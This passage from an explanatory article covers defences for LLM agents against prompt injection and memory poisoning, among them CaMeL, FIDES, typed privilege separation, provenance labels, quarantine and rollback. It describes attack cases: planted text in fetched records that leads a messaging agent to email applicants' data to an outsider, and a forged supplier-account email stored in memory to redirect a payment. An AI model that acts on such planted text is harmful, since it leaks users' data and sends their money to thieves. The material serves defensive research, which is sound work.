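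Kolluri and colleagues argue that a comparison with an undefended agent is unfair, because many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. They instead measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking for approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24%, FIDES completed 50%, and their own system, Prudentia, completed 59%. Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and gives the planner the policies that apply, so the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. By this measure, the labels save people work, though a policy check can't catch a harmless misunderstanding that a person might have noticed.

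### When the next agent reads the text as an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a team of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The main agent never showed the records to its planner, but it included a summary of them in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted text as an instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

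Such attacks were rare in a larger test that ran 949 attacks on each of the five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and every remaining success involved text that had become trusted on its way to another agent. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

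The fix was to give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it moves. With this change, no attack succeeded, but completion on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The tests used no policies on data, so they measured whether an attacker could add an action, but not whether a false value could misdirect a permitted action.

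### Why free text is the hard case

A planner sometimes has to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have the reader answer yes or no and let the planner see that answer. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general method. The reader can send the planner whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance, but never free text.

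The amount of information shows why this helps. A choice among *k* values carries log₂ *k* bits, so a choice among eight carries 3 bits. A passage of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to

200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits.

Real sentences carry much less information than arbitrary sequences of tokens could, because most sequences are nonsense, but they still have ample room for an instruction. A choice among eight values limits an attacker to eight outcomes that the designer has already considered.

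Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. Both columns give percentages, with the undefended agent first and the defended one second.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8 / 22.4 | 31.7 / 0.0 |
| Arranging meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0 / 91.0 | 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3 / 45.0 | 98.9 / 0.0 |

In the shopping test, the reader gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The planner saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. For meetings, the reader chose from a fixed list of time slots. Neither the shopping agent nor the meeting agent performed measurably worse with these limits.

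Bug reports were harder to reduce to fields. The model that read the report passed on the type of bug and the files and line numbers to examine. Another model, which hadn't seen the report, wrote three possible plans, and a judge that had seen the report returned the number of the best plan. The defended agent still fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended one, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to how important the written descriptions are.

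A restricted type keeps out instructions but not false values. Someone who posts enough fake reviews can raise the median score using only valid numbers. An eight-digit account number carries only about 27 bits and can't contain an instruction, but it passes the type check whether it belongs to a supplier or a thief. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception. The number of bits in a value also doesn't show how much harm it can do, since one false "yes" may be enough to release a payment.

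Text that only a person will read, such as a summary, can stay hidden from the planner. Tasks are more difficult when the text has to determine what the agent does next, as when the agent works through a to-do list in an email, follows a repair guide for an unfamiliar machine, or responds to an unexpected objection in a contract negotiation. In these tasks, a designer can't list the possible values in advance, because the agent needs the text for a step nobody has anticipated.

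Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as having steps that depend on what the agent reads, compared with 44% in banking and 43% on Slack. Some of these tasks would need only a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. Others require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES blocks by design.

### One entry from an email to a payment

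A saved note carries text from one session to another, much as a request carries it from one agent to another. If the software loads the note into a later planner's instructions, the planner treats any untrusted text in it as trusted. A dual-model design therefore protects memory only if each entry keeps its provenance label, the machine-readable record of its source. The software must write this label and store it separately from the text so that an attacker can't imitate it and a model can't reword it.

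Suppose a user has told a company's assistant that Marlow Paper is a supplier and that the company pays it within 30 days. An email from a stranger then claims that Marlow has a new bank account.

1. **Write.** The agent saves the new account number. The software records the email's identifier, sender and date, and labels the entry untrusted.
2. **Merge.** The memory system combines the two entries into one supplier record. If it writes them as a single sentence, the whole record becomes untrusted. If it keeps separate fields, the 30-day term stays trusted and only the account number is untrusted.
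3. **Recall.** A month later, the user asks the assistant to pay Marlow's £400 invoice. The planner receives the trusted fields and the name of a variable that holds the account number.
4. **Payment.** The planner writes a payment call that uses the variable. The policy requires a trusted account number, so the software stops the call, shows the user the number and the email it came from, and asks for confirmation.

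Without the label, the last step would look like a routine payment to the account on file. The software never checked whether the email was true, so it would also have stopped a genuine change of account. The user can find out whether the change is genuine by calling Marlow on a number that didn't come from the email.

The same email would cause less trouble in a lower-stakes task. If the user asked for a list of recent messages from suppliers, the policy could let the assistant show the untrusted number, as long as the assistant named the source.

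### Labels that survive rewriting

A memory system can lose a label whenever it rewrites an entry. Lin and colleagues therefore call for a record tracing every entry back to its original sources through each summary and merge. In practice, the software would list the entries or sources each new entry was made from and give it the lowest trust level among them.

Rewriting can make a claim sound more certain. In PASB, a benchmark described by Lin and colleagues, stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. A claim should therefore keep its label even when a model rewrites it more cleanly or firmly. Merging duplicates carries a similar risk, because software might keep the trusted entry's label but the untrusted entry's wording.

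Distilled lessons are the hardest case. They deliberately omit their sources, so the software would have to take the label from the record of the original task. If the agent read a web page during that task, the lesson is untrusted, and a strict planner is not allowed to read it. Most useful tasks involve some outside text, so this rule would keep most learned skills from the planner. An operator could allow untrusted lessons only in tasks without consequential actions, or have a person approve them, but either choice gives up part of what the agent learned.

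Lin and colleagues describe MemLineage, one of two recent designs that carry labels into persistent memory. It signs the record of each entry's source, notes which entries came from which, and checks this history before a sensitive action. It estimates how strongly each source contributed to a new entry. Its guarantee fails if the estimate for an important link falls below a threshold, so a heavily reworded claim might get past the check.

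The other design, Louck's TMA-NM, ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin. Summarizing the entry, having a trusted tool repeat its claim, or planting several entries that agree with it can't raise that authority. Louck checked the rule with a formal model of limited size and added a more general mathematical argument. Both assume that the software labelled the origins correctly, and neither measures how many tasks an agent could still complete under the rule.

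### When most of the store becomes untrusted

Labels can spread very fast. If a share *p* of the source entries is untrusted and each summary covers *n* randomly chosen entries, the share of summaries that end up untrusted is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If 5% of entries are untrusted, about 19% of summaries become untrusted when each covers four entries, and 64% when each covers 20. If the system then combines those larger summaries in groups of five, more than 99% of the results are untrusted. The label then hardly distinguishes entries, so either the agent has to ask for approval constantly or the operator relaxes the policy.

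LinEra, a deletion system described by Lin and colleagues, provides some experimental evidence of this. Like the lowest-trust rule, it counts every source that the model could see while writing an entry as a parent of that entry. In ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked on four turns at a time, close to the 3.9% given by the formula. If those turns had been untrusted instead of deleted, the same shares of the memories would have become untrusted.

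A memory system can slow the spread by summarising small groups, keeping separate fields, and never mixing trusted and untrusted entries in one summary. Costa and colleagues also mention research on identifying which messages influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone. The new answer is about as useful as the original and can often carry a better label.

Ranking untrusted entries lower, instead of blocking them, has a similar drawback. According to Lin and colleagues, Karunanidhi found that stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy under attack but could also exclude true evidence. An assistant that answers questions about incoming email gets nearly all its evidence from untrusted sources.

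### Who may raise an entry's trust

Someone must be able to raise the trust level of a true entry, because otherwise trust levels in the store can only fall. Prudentia lets the agent ask its user to endorse a piece of text before the planner reads it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten; otherwise, the user has to approve each one.

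That convenience is also a risk, because endorsing a whole email covers every sentence in it, including any that the user missed. In their test, Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would stop malicious actions. They warn of confirmation fatigue, where people who see too many requests approve them without reading, and they leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

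PerMIT, which Lin and colleagues also describe, is safer because it uses a narrower approval, in which the user confirms an exact value for use with a particular tool. Confirming Marlow's account number for payments would approve only that number, not the rest of the email, and a different number would need a new confirmation. The single-user version has a computer-checked proof. An extension that lets a community endorse values relies on further assumptions about probability.

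The agent should not be able to promote its own notes, because an attacker who controlled the agent could then promote them too. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running self-improving agents, an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself, and only a person can approve a "recipe". Where L3M separates writing a program from running it, the approval covers the program's exact contents, so any later change voids it.

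Repetition is poor grounds for promoting an entry. The agent may have recalled an entry 50 times without a complaint only because nobody checked it, and five entries that agree may all come from the same attacker. A match with a record that the agent can't edit, such as the company's supplier register, is much better evidence. Users must also specify what they are consenting to, because in Rehberger's attack on Gemini, a plain "yes" to an unrelated question was enough to trigger a save.

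### Expiry and quarantine

If poison gets past all these defenses, an expiry date limits how long it can do harm. The time limit has to run from the original source, because if each summary or reuse restarts it, a false claim that the agent keeps rewriting will never expire. Lin and colleagues point out that retaining frequently used entries can preserve poison this way, and they cite an attack, Zombie Agents, in which later memory updates renew the planted text. Expiry also removes true entries, so it suits temporary facts better than a supplier's address that someone needs once a year.

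Quarantine takes a suspicious entry out of search but keeps it for investigation. It is a sensible response to a detector's alarm because such alarms are often false and an operator can reverse the quarantine. The software also has to withdraw entries derived from the suspicious one, such as summaries, or searches will still return its claims. Both measures are mostly proposals so far, and there is little evidence on how well either contains an actual attack.

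### Deleting an entry and everything derived from it

To remove poison completely, the software follows the derivation records forward from the bad entry and either deletes each item derived from it or rebuilds the item from the remaining sources. In the Marlow example, it would delete the account number, rebuild the supplier record from what the user originally said, and withdraw any skill the agent had learned from using the false number.

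Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills from old ones over several rounds. Some of the original skills were harmful. Deleting only those skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also deleting all the skills learned from them, directly or indirectly, recovered more, but not everything. The researchers knew exactly which skills these were, but an operator would need complete records to identify them.

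LinEra uses encryption to enforce this kind of deletion. Once someone deletes a source, nobody can read its recorded descendants, even with a copy of the store and its current keys. But in a test where each summary covered a whole session, deleting 1% of the turns cut the agent's score on questions about the conversations from 27.8 to 13.8. With four-turn summaries, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. Small summaries therefore limit the damage from a repair as well as the spread of untrusted labels.

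A more selective method keeps entries with independent support and recomputes only the steps that depended on the fault. Lin and colleagues report that this improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some faults came back later.

An operator without derivation records can restore the entire memory from an earlier snapshot, as ChronoMem does. This needs a snapshot from before the poison arrived, and it discards everything the agent has learned since. Lin and colleagues add a condition. Let *L*(*M*) be the usable contents of memory *M*, and let *Pₜ* apply the deletions and access rules in force at the current time *t*. A rollback to an earlier time *t*₀ should give

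*L*(rollback(*Mₜ*, *t*₀)) = *Pₜ*(*L*(*M*ₜ₀)).

Without *Pₜ*, the snapshot could bring back private details that a user had since deleted, or let a former colleague see notes again.

Poison may also remain outside the memory store, in a summary or plan that the agent is still using or in cached vectors. One method restores the agent to an earlier, unpoisoned state and replays the later steps without the bad text, but it works only if the software can repeat the run exactly.

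Rolling back an agent's memory does not undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in the field and argues that such outside effects must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them. A company that logged which memory entries each payment relied on could at least find all the payments made to the false Marlow account and ask the bank to reverse them.
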